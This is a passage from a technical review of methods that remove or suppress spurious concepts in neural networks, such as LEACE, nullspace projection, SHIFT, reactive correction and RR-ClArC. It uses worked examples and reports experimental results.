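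Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict the concept and project the activations onto its nullspace, the set of vectors for which the classifier outputs 0. They then train a second classifier on the projected activations, project again, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension.

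They tested this on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, for words strongly associated with men or women. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before the projection and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network trained on the same projected embeddings still reached 85.0%, so most of the information about gender remained in a form that linear classifiers could not use.

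The method can also remove more than necessary. The previous section had a layer with activations $a_1 = q + n$ and $a_2 = n$, where $q$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated to it. The best classifier for $q$ has weights (1, −1). Projecting onto its nullspace turns both activations into $q/2 + n$, which still contains the concept. The next round sets both activations to 0. This removes the rest of $q$, but also removes $n$, which the network may have needed.

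*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to predict as the 35 rounds did, and changed the similarities between other words less. The projection removed the difference between the average embeddings of the two groups, which is the same direction as the pattern CAV. In the example, this direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves $n$ intact in the second activation.

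Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one projection can be enough. They proved that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant answer if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Equal averages guarantee this because the usual loss functions are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss on the examples that share a concept value is never lower than its loss at their average activation. If these averages are all the same, the classifier gives the same answer at each of them, and always giving that answer would do at least as well.

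Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. Its formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The method subtracts the average activation and applies the matrix $W$, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. The matrix $P$ then keeps only the part that correlates with the concept. $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling, and the method subtracts the result from the original activations.

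In the example with $q$ and $n$, LEACE uses the classifier's direction, (1, −1), to measure the amount $q$ of the concept in an input, and then subtracts that amount along the pattern direction, (1, 0). This leaves $n$ in both activations, plus a constant in the first. Both kinds of CAV from the previous section are therefore useful, the classifier's for detecting the concept and the pattern for removing it.

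Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, a language model from 2018, by trying to remove information about each word's part of speech from one layer. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, but the part of speech was still partly detectable. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, and a linear classifier could no longer detect the part of speech.

### What a linear guarantee leaves open

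Equal averages hide a concept only from linear classifiers. Suppose an activation is always 0 when a concept is absent and either −1 or 1, equally often, when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, but squaring the activation reveals the concept. The layers of a network are not linear, so later layers may be able to recover what LEACE hid at an intermediate layer. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) addresses this problem by using neural networks as the classifiers that guide the projections. Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a concept from every non-linear classifier is infeasible without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

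Belrose and colleagues also tried erasing a concept at every layer in turn, each time using the activations that the already edited earlier layers produced. When they erased parts of speech from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions changed nothing. The model evidently depends on linear information about parts of speech. Part of speech is a very broad concept, though, and they say that tests with much narrower ones are still needed.

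Another gap in the guarantee matters more for spurious concepts. LEACE equalises averages over the whole dataset, and in a biased dataset the valid feature also predicts the spurious one. The thousand training images from the first section show the consequences. Images with a watermark have average activations of (0.96, 1), because 98% of them belong to class A, and images without one have (−0.96, 0). The difference is (1.92, 1), most of it in shape. LEACE removes the watermark along this direction:

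| Group | Images | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with watermark | 490 | (1, 1) | (0.04, 0.5) |
| A without watermark | 10 | (1, 0) | (1.96, 0.5) |
| B with watermark | 10 | (−1, 1) | (−1.96, 0.5) |
| B without watermark | 490 | (−1, 0) | (−0.04, 0.5) |

The guarantee holds, since the average is now (0, 0.5) both with and without a watermark. But for 980 of the 1,000 images, the shape value is now only 0.04 from the boundary between the classes, down from 1, and a little noise would be enough to mix up the classes. Anyone who knows an image's class can also still detect the watermark, because class A images have a shape value of 0.04 with a watermark and 1.96 without.

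Setting the watermark activation to 0 would have repaired this classifier without changing the shape information. It would not have met LEACE's standard, because shape alone still predicts the watermark 98% of the time. That may be a reason to remove some of the shape information if the goal is to keep an attribute secret, but doing so causes damage if the goal is to make the classifier ignore watermarks.

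He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. If a yes-or-no concept correlates with a yes-or-no task, no edit can hide the concept from linear classifiers both in the whole dataset and within each class without removing all linear information about the task. They tested LEACE on the activations of four vision models, using 85 pairs of celebrity-portrait attributes. The concept remained detectable within classes for all four models, and tests on the whole dataset understated the problem more when the correlation was stronger. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each class, which would leave shape untouched in the watermark example. In chest X-rays where a chest tube correlated strongly with the diagnosis, this version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. Both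 versions guarantee equal averages only on the data used to compute the edit, so the concept may still be detectable in new images.

The difference between the whole dataset and its classes may also explain a result in the LEACE experiments. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women and men of the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. Linear classifiers could no longer predict gender across all the biographies, but LEACE doesn't guarantee this within each profession, which is where the gap is measured. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 2020, and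 in their experiments on professions they trained each round's gender classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession.

### When the probe learns the wrong thing

Nullspace projection and Class Artifact Compensation both rely on a probe, a classifier trained to detect the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that this makes such methods unsafe. Researchers already knew that a probe will use other features if they make it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can use other features even when the concept's own features already allow perfect accuracy.

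Projecting out a probe's direction can also remove a correlated concept, because many linear classifiers use the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest examples. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for profession and one for gender, and a probe is trained to predict gender. Most people in the data have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A few have (−1, 3) or (1, −3), so their gender is unusually obvious but their profession is atypical for it. A probe that uses only the second activation classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weighs the two activations equally also classifies everyone correctly, and its margin is about 1.41, so training selects it. Projecting out its direction sends both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which removes profession as well as gender for most people.

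Kumar and colleagues assume in their proof that the representation is fixed and keeps the concept and the task in separate activations, but they do not assume this in their experiments. They started with classifiers trained not to use the concept, which a sound removal method should not affect. They then applied nullspace projection while keeping the classifiers fixed. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of words such as "nobody" or "never". The classifier ended up guessing at random at every level of correlation between concept and task except zero. On two tasks with Twitter messages, accuracy fell below 60%.

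Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues used artificial sentences so they could vary the concept, which was sentence length, and measure the effect on the classifier. When accuracy began to drop, which is the usual signal to stop, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points in one setting. The classifier had not used length before the removal. The projection had mixed length features with task features, so activations that had represented only the task now also varied with length.

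They found similar faults in adversarial removal, which trains the network to do its task while preventing a probe from detecting the concept. On three of four datasets, adversarial removal did not noticeably reduce the network's reliance on the concept. They conjecture that any method guided by a probe will have such problems, and recommend testing each method on a classifier that does not use the concept, to see whether the method harms it.

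LEACE, published a year later, avoids the margin problem because it computes averages and covariances instead of training a probe. But as the watermark table shows, when the concept and the task are correlated in the data, LEACE still attributes part of the task to the concept, as probes do. In the extreme case, where every class A image has a watermark and no class B image does, LEACE would reduce the shape value of all images to 0. The labels then can't separate the concept from the task, so the information needed to do so has to come from somewhere else.

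### Letting a person decide which features to switch off

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) get this information from a person's judgement. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), doesn't require examples that break the correlation or advance knowledge of the spurious concept.

It starts from a classifier built on a language model, and from sparse autoencoders trained on the model's layers. These express each activation vector as a sum of features plus an error:

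$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is what the autoencoder fails to capture. For each feature, a program uses gradients to estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if $f_i$ were 0, because switching off every feature in turn would take too long. For each of the features with the largest effects, a person reads the texts on which it is most active and the words whose probability it changes, then decides whether it is relevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of rejecting features that detect feminine pronouns when the task is to recognise professions. The edit sets the rejected features to 0 on every input and leaves the rest of the sum, including $\varepsilon(x)$, unchanged. An optional last step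 retrains the classifier on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the extreme case. Their training data had only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The program found 67 influential features, and Marks and colleagues switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant. The table shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's profession, how often it matched their gender (50% would mean no relation), and its accuracy for profession in whichever of the four groups it did worst on.

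| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then trained again | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

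With retraining, SHIFT came within three percentage points of a classifier trained on all four groups. The retraining again used only the male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could have gone back to relying on gender, but the remaining features apparently contained too little information about it.

The fourth and fifth rows show the value of using features and human judgement. A program that used the balanced data to choose the 55 features with the most influence on gender did worse in the worst group than Marks and colleagues did by reading. Choosing single neurons in the same way did worse still. Marks and colleagues gave up judging neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none. Crowdworkers also found the features easier to interpret, rating the influential features for this task at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability and the influential neurons at 36.0.

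These results come from one pair of professions and a model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues chose the dataset for its link with gender, so they knew what to look for when they judged the features. The method doesn't require this knowledge, but someone without it might have kept some of the 55 features. The autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and any information about gender in that remainder remains after the edit.

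The 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues on CLIP suggests that similar features also affect the answers of a much larger model. But the experiment deliberately damaged the model, and using such features to repair a classifier is a harder test. Peng and colleagues prefer a plain linear classifier when the concept is known, but that preference doesn't apply to the biographies of male professors and female nurses, because a linear classifier needs labels that distinguish the concept from the task, and these biographies have none. SHIFT has the clearest advantage in such cases, provided that the autoencoder has separate features for the concept and the task and that a person can tell them apart.

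## Limiting side effects on other concepts and classes

When a concept and the task share features, an edit meant to remove a watermark's influence on a network can also change its answers on images without a watermark. This harm has three sources, and no single remedy addresses all of them.

### Three sources of harm

Two concepts can share a direction. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) computed a CAV for the bright lamp reflections in some of the photographs used by a skin lesion classifier. They then looked for images without reflections whose activations lay far along this CAV. These images showed pale skin or white patches, which could matter for the diagnosis. In a network trained on computer-rendered birds, the CAV of one background object had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction of a bird class whose training pictures never contained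 the object. Projecting out such a CAV also removes part of the network's representation of the class.

One concept can also imply another. In an example from Lee and colleagues, "car" implies "wheel" and "wheel" implies "round". A more accurate CAV doesn't solve this problem, because even an edit that changes only roundness will break any part of the network that recognises wheels by their roundness.

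A concept can be misleading for one class and valid for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Stripes are a poor reason to answer "horse" but the best way to tell a zebra from a horse. An edit that suppresses stripes in every image corrects the horse class but makes zebras harder to recognise.

### The ripple effect

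Lee and colleagues call these side effects the "ripple effect", a term they take from research on editing facts in language models, where it originally meant changes that ought to happen. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, point out that one new fact makes others out of date. If an edit gives the musician Prince another sibling, the model should also change its answer about his siblings' professions, but not its answer about his mother.

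Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that edit a model's weights, counting only edits that had succeeded for the fact itself. On questions about related facts, the edited models averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. In the failures they examined for one method, ROME, the model kept its old answer only about a quarter of the time and otherwise gave a new wrong answer or none. Writing the new fact into the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, worked better, with accuracy 29 percentage points higher than ROME's on LLaMA. But a prompt affects only the prediction it is used for, so it has to be repeated every time.

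Later papers mostly use "ripple effect" for unwanted changes, as Lee and colleagues do. The difference between wanted and unwanted changes matters for concepts too, because one has to decide which other concepts should change with the edited one, and which should not, before counting side effects.

Shared directions may make some unwanted changes predictable. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that such changes come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap before any edit, as the cosine similarity between the activations for two facts at one layer. They then edited one fact of each pair and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. Across three language models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between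 overlap and change was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for an older measure based on gradients. They chose the 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise correlations, and they worked with facts, not visual concepts. Still, the measure takes so little computation that comparing a CAV with the directions of other concepts before an edit seems worthwhile.

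### Keeping the directions apart

If concept directions overlap only because the concepts occur together in the data, one can try to compute directions that overlap less. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) train the CAVs of many concepts together and add a penalty for every pair that is not at right angles. In celebrity portraits, the ordinary CAV for "necktie" overlapped with those of other concepts common in pictures of men. When they moved a portrait along this CAV in an image generator, the person gained a necktie but also a moustache or glasses. The new CAV added the necktie with much less of these other features.

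Erogullari and colleagues also tested removing a concept. They put a timestamp on 40% of the portraits of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and made a white box appear far more often with the timestamp than without it. Projecting out the ordinary CAV for "timestamp" improved accuracy only slightly on timestamped images and lowered it markedly on clean ones. With the new CAV, the network did well on both. However, the method protects only concepts that someone has listed and labelled. They also found that too strong a penalty produces directions that no longer represent their concepts.

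*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which protects the task instead. Like LEACE, SPLICE hides a concept from every linear classifier, but it also keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. In the watermark example, LEACE left a shape value of 0.04 for the common class A images and 1.96 for the rare ones without a watermark. Applying SPLICE to the same thousand images gives 0.51 and 25. This returns the class A average to 1, its value before the edit, but only by rescaling the shape values, so the rare images are still 49 times as far from the boundary as the common ones.

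Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier retrained on the edited activations, without any penalty on its weights, makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. The choice between the two methods matters when the rest of the network stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model. They tried to remove stereotypes about professions from Llama 3 8B while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which one additional point on each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means the score had no influence.

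| Edit | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

These edits were at the last layer. SPLICE sometimes fails at middle layers, where preserving the covariance can distort the activations badly.

### Correcting only when a condition holds

Neither method helps with the zebras, because both change every image. Reactive correction, the proposal of Bareeva and colleagues, leaves most images alone. It uses the projection from the previous section, but a rule $r$ first decides which spurious concepts to remove from input $x$:

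$$h_r(a) = \begin{cases} h(a,\, r(x)) & \text{if } r(x) \neq \varnothing \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations, and $h(a, r(x))$ projects out the directions of all concepts in the set $r(x)$. If the set is empty, the activations stay unchanged.

Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions for removing a concept. The class condition is met when the network's first answer is a class for which the concept is known to mislead it. For example, "stripes" would be removed if the answer was "horse" but not if it was "zebra". The artifact condition is met when a linear classifier detects the concept in the activations. One can also require both conditions. Bareeva and colleagues suggest finer conditions, such as whether the concept influenced this particular answer or whether an expert asks for the correction, but did not test them. Penalties during retraining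 can also be limited to one class.

With the inaccurate CAV (0.6, 0.8), the projection made the two-number classifier wrong on both clean images. If the projection runs only when a detector finds a watermark, both are classified correctly. If it runs only when the classifier initially predicts A, the clean class B image is classified correctly but the clean class A image is still misclassified. Neither condition helps the class B image with the prominent watermark, because the projection still runs on it with the same inaccurate CAV and gives the same wrong output, 1.04.

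The experiments used three standard image networks and three datasets. The "backdoor" bird dataset had two classes. A third of the class 0 training images contained a green box, and these images were relabelled as class 1. The "shortcut" bird dataset had ten classes, and half the images of one class contained some of ten particular background objects. The skin images came from the public ISIC2019 collection, where plasters, pen marks and reflections correlate with the diagnosis. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in per cent.

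| Data and network | Original | Always project | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor birds, ResNet18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Backdoor birds, VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| Backdoor birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Shortcut birds, ResNet18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Shortcut birds, VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
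| Shortcut birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Skin images, ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Skin images, VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Skin images, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

On the skin images, projecting every time lowered accuracy by 16 to 34 percentage points, while projecting only when both conditions were met lowered it by less than one. The larger losses are striking because the CAVs were unusually good. Bareeva and colleagues computed them from pairs of images that differed only in the artifact, which is rarely possible in practice. Removing ten directions from the shortcut birds still left two of the networks with accuracy well below the 10% expected from guessing.

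The class condition failed for ResNet18 on the backdoor birds because the green box had made the network predict class 1. The network also predicts class 1 for clean birds of that class, so they all met the condition, and the projection changed the prediction for many of them to class 0.

Doing nothing would preserve accuracy on clean images, so a correction should also raise accuracy on images with the artifact. With the artifact condition, ResNet18's accuracy on birds with a green box rose from 12% to 97%. But VGG16 got 27% of these birds right before the correction and no more than that after any version of it, so for that network the condition only prevented damage from a projection that didn't work. Delzer and Bender's comparison with retraining includes only the unconditional projection, so it doesn't show how the conditional one would perform against retraining.

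### When the condition is wrong

If a condition misses an image that needs correcting, the network gives its uncorrected answer. Bareeva and colleagues saw this effect when they pasted a reflection onto every skin image in a test set. VGG16 classified 20.1% of these images correctly without correction, 56.8% with the projection always on, and 47.7% with the class condition, but only 27.6% with the artifact condition. They attribute the artifact condition's low score to missed corrections. The artifact detector had been 93.4% accurate on held-out images from the original collection, but it may have been worse at recognising pasted reflections. For the other two networks, always projecting did worse than no correction, and the class condition did best.

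A condition can also hold for a clean image, and the projection then does its full damage to that image. This is easy to overlook when the artifact is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images have a watermark and the detector is right 95% of the time on images of either kind. It finds 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 clean images, so most of the images that the projection changes never had a watermark. The problem grows with the number of artifacts. Ten such detectors with independent errors would together flag about 40% of clean images. False alarms may be why VGG16 lost four points on the shortcut birds with the artifact condition alone, but none when both conditions were required.

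### Logical constraints on concepts

A condition says when to apply an edit, but it doesn't keep "car", "wheel" and "round" consistent with one another. Lee and colleagues propose stating such dependencies as logical rules and making the network obey them. One way to do this is to add a penalty for broken rules during training, such as the semantic loss of Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. If the network gives concept $i$ the probability $p_i$, the loss for a rule is, up to a constant factor,

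$$L = -\ln \sum_{s\, \models\, \text{rule}} \;\; \prod_{i \text{ true in } s} p_i \prod_{i \text{ false in } s} (1 - p_i)$$

The sum runs over every combination $s$ of true and false concepts that satisfies the rule, and equals the probability that the rule would hold if each concept were drawn independently.

Suppose the rule is "car implies wheel", but the network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and "wheel" only 0.2, perhaps because an edit to "round" has damaged "wheel".

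| Car | Wheel | Probability | Rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | no |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.28, so the loss is −ln 0.28 ≈ 1.27. If the probability of "wheel" rises to 0.9, the probability that the rule is broken drops to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the loss falls to −ln 0.91 ≈ 0.09.

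Lowering "car" to 0.1 would work just as well. The rule would then hold with probability 0.92, for a loss of about 0.08. The semantic loss only measures whether the concepts agree, so a network could reduce it by no longer recognising cars. Training therefore also needs labels, or some other term that keeps the probability of "car" accurate. The rule can also be wrong for a particular picture, such as one of a car whose wheels are hidden in deep snow.

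Xu and colleagues tested the loss on networks' final outputs. Their main rule was that each image belongs to exactly one class, which lets a network learn from images without labels. With 100 labelled handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. On pictures of clothing, it rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. When all the images had labels, the loss made almost no difference. The loss also made networks much more likely to output valid rankings and paths through a grid. Rules over many variables can take a lot of computation to evaluate, because the number of combinations doubles with each added variable, and they need special reasoning software.

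Applying rules like these to concepts inside a network is still mostly a proposal. Lee and colleagues suggest training the concept directions and the network together, so that the directions still fit as the weights change. They also suggest adding a permanent step that projects or skews the activations so that they satisfy the rules. They cite one proof of concept for this step, in which each concept was a single neuron, and say the step has not yet been tested on varied image datasets or with more expressive rules.

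## Changing the weights so that the model relies less on a concept

Most of the edits described so far alter the network's activations but not its weights. One can also change the weights so that later layers no longer respond to the concept, either by training the network further with a penalty for relying on the concept or by calculating new weights for a single layer directly.

### Adding the explanation to the training objective

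Ordinary training minimises a task loss, which is small when the network's answers match the labels. If a watermark predicts the label, relying on it lowers this loss, so more training on the same data won't remove the fault. Explanation-guided learning adds a loss for wrong explanations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the general objective as the sum of these two losses, and note that an earlier survey by Gao and colleagues adds a third term to regularise the explanations:

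$$\min_f \;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f(x), y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}\big(e(f, x),\, \tilde e\big) \;+\; \mu\, R\big(e(f, x)\big)$$

Here $e(f, x)$ is an explanation of the network's answer for input $x$, and $\tilde e$ is what a person thinks the explanation should be. The second term grows as $e(f, x)$ and $\tilde e$ become more different. The third is a general constraint on explanations, such as a preference for sparse ones, and many methods leave it out. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much each term counts. Because training follows the gradient of the whole sum, the explanation is usually differentiable.

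Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied this idea to pixels. For each training image $n$, a person marks the pixels that should not matter by setting $A_{nd} = 1$ for pixel $d$. The loss is

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk} \Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

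where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $\theta_i$ are the weights. The middle term is large if a small change to a marked pixel would change the predictions. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels, not to enlarge those of relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a correct gradient should be.

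They tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training images the shade of the patch depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. The same network reached 96% on test digits without patches. When they marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to the same level.

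Choosing $\lambda_1$ is hard because the usual method is to pick the value with the best accuracy on validation images, and these often contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value left the network no better than guessing.

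A pixel mask works only if the cue is confined to part of the image. A brighter exposure or a colour cast affects the whole image, including the object, so the mask has to cover the whole image too. The penalty then discourages the network from responding to any change in the image, whether in brightness or in shape. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks are difficult to specify when single pixels mean nothing to the user.

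### Penalising concept sensitivity

A CAV can represent brightness as a direction even though no set of pixels can. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore penalise the concept sensitivity in place of the pixel gradients. Their method, RR-ClArC, extends Class Artifact Compensation and adds this term to the task loss:

$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v\big)^2$$

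The square makes positive and negative sensitivity equally costly. As in the augmentative version, only the layers after $l$ are trainable.

In the two-number classifier, the output is shape + 2 × watermark and the correct CAV is (0, 1). The sensitivity is 2, so the penalty is 4. The penalty reaches zero when the watermark's weight does, and the weight on shape can stay at 1. With a moderate $\lambda$, the watermark's weight will stop somewhat above zero, because relying on the watermark still lowers the task loss on the biased images.

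With the inaccurate CAV (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 and the penalty is 4.84. Any weights at right angles to this CAV reduce the penalty to zero, for example (1, −0.75). With these weights, a watermark counts as evidence for class B. A class A image with a prominent watermark, (1, 3), has an output of 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so the network misclassifies it. The four groups in the first section's table would not reveal this error, because their watermarks are weaker and the network classifies all four correctly.

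This is still better than the projection's result with the same CAV. The projection left weights of (−0.32, 0.24), which is (1, −0.75) multiplied by −0.32, and misclassified every clean image. Both sets of weights satisfy the penalty, but only fine-tuning includes a task loss, which keeps the weight on shape positive.

RR-ClArC can also correct one class and leave the others alone. If $h$ gives a score for every class, the penalty becomes

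$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \big(\nabla\,[\,m \cdot h(f_l(x))\,] \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $m$ contains one number per class. With a 1 for "horse" and 0 everywhere else, the network learns to ignore stripes when scoring horses but can still use them for zebras. To correct every class, one might set all the numbers to 1, but then a sensitivity of 3 for one class would cancel a sensitivity of −3 for another. Dreyer and colleagues instead draw each number at random from 1 and −1 for every image. For these two classes the penalty is then 0 half the time and 36 otherwise, an average of 18, which is the sum of the two squares.

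They tested the method on three standard image networks and four datasets:

- hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, where they brightened a fifth of the images of one group;
- skin lesions, where they hid a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of some melanoma images, which people can hardly see;
- ImageNet, where they put a timestamp on half the pictures of "tench", a fish;
- celebrity portraits, where people with collars are seldom blond and the network used collars to predict hair colour.

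All networks were fine-tuned for ten epochs. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy, in per cent, first on clean test images and then on test images with the artifact.

| Dataset | No correction | Pixel penalty | Projection | Augmentative version | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays (brightness) | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Skin (hidden message) | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
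| ImageNet (timestamp) | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| Portraits (collar) | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

The pixel penalty did not help with brightness, as one would expect, but worked well on collars, which have a clear outline. RR-ClArC had the best or joint best accuracy on images with the artifact for all twelve pairs of network and dataset, but some of its leads were under one percentage point, and on the portraits the standard errors for two of the networks were about three points. It also reduced accuracy on clean images more with EfficientNet-B0, from 84.2% to 78.7% on skin lesions and from 96.6% to 92.0% on portraits.

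Dreyer and colleagues tested the class vector on the timestamp. They picked the 20 ImageNet classes, such as "digital clock", whose scores rose most when a timestamp appeared. With VGG-16, the projection and the augmentative version both lowered accuracy on clean pictures of these classes. RR-ClArC also lowered it when it penalised every class, but not when it penalised only "tench".

The choice of direction mattered as much here as in the worked example. In VGG-16, the pattern CAV had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change that the artifact caused, while CAVs from classifiers stayed below 0.6. RR-ClArC also recovered clearly more accuracy with the pattern CAV on all three datasets where Dreyer and colleagues added the artifact themselves. The penalty increased the training time for VGG-16 by about 20%, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty, which requires propagating the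 gradient all the way back to the image.

### Taking the concept from a teacher model

RR-ClArC takes its CAV from the network it corrects, which is risky if that network has learned little about the concept. A network trained only on red zeros may have no direction for "red" apart from its direction for "zero". *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) calls the network to correct the student, and computes the CAV with the help of a second network, the teacher, which was trained on far more images. The teacher was DINO, a large vision transformer trained without labels.

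A direction in the teacher's activations has no meaning in the student's, which may differ in number. Gupta and colleagues therefore first train an autoencoder on the concept images, such as patches of flat colour and white shapes on black. Its encoder approximates the student's activations for an image from the teacher's, and its decoder recovers the teacher's activations from that approximation. They then compute the CAV as usual, by training a linear classifier on the encoder's outputs. The whole process takes less than a minute because it needs only 50 to 200 images per concept.

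The student then trains on its task loss $L_o$ plus a concept loss:

$$L_C(x) = \big|\cos\big(\nabla L_o(f_l(x)),\, v\big)\big|$$

This loss depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. In the two-number classifier, it starts at $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. Dividing both weights by ten would not change this loss, but would cut RR-ClArC's penalty from 4 to 0.04, even though the classifier would still rely on the watermark just as much relative to shape. Minimising $1 - L_C$ instead makes the network more sensitive to a concept.

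Gupta and colleagues found that the loss worked better when they compared activations within an intermediate layer. No labels exist for such a layer, so they made a target from class prototypes. They sort the activations of each class's training images into $K$ clusters, with $K = 7$ working best, and use the cluster centres $P_k$ as the class's prototypes. The average squared distance to them,

$$L_p(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_l(x) - P_k \rVert^2,$$

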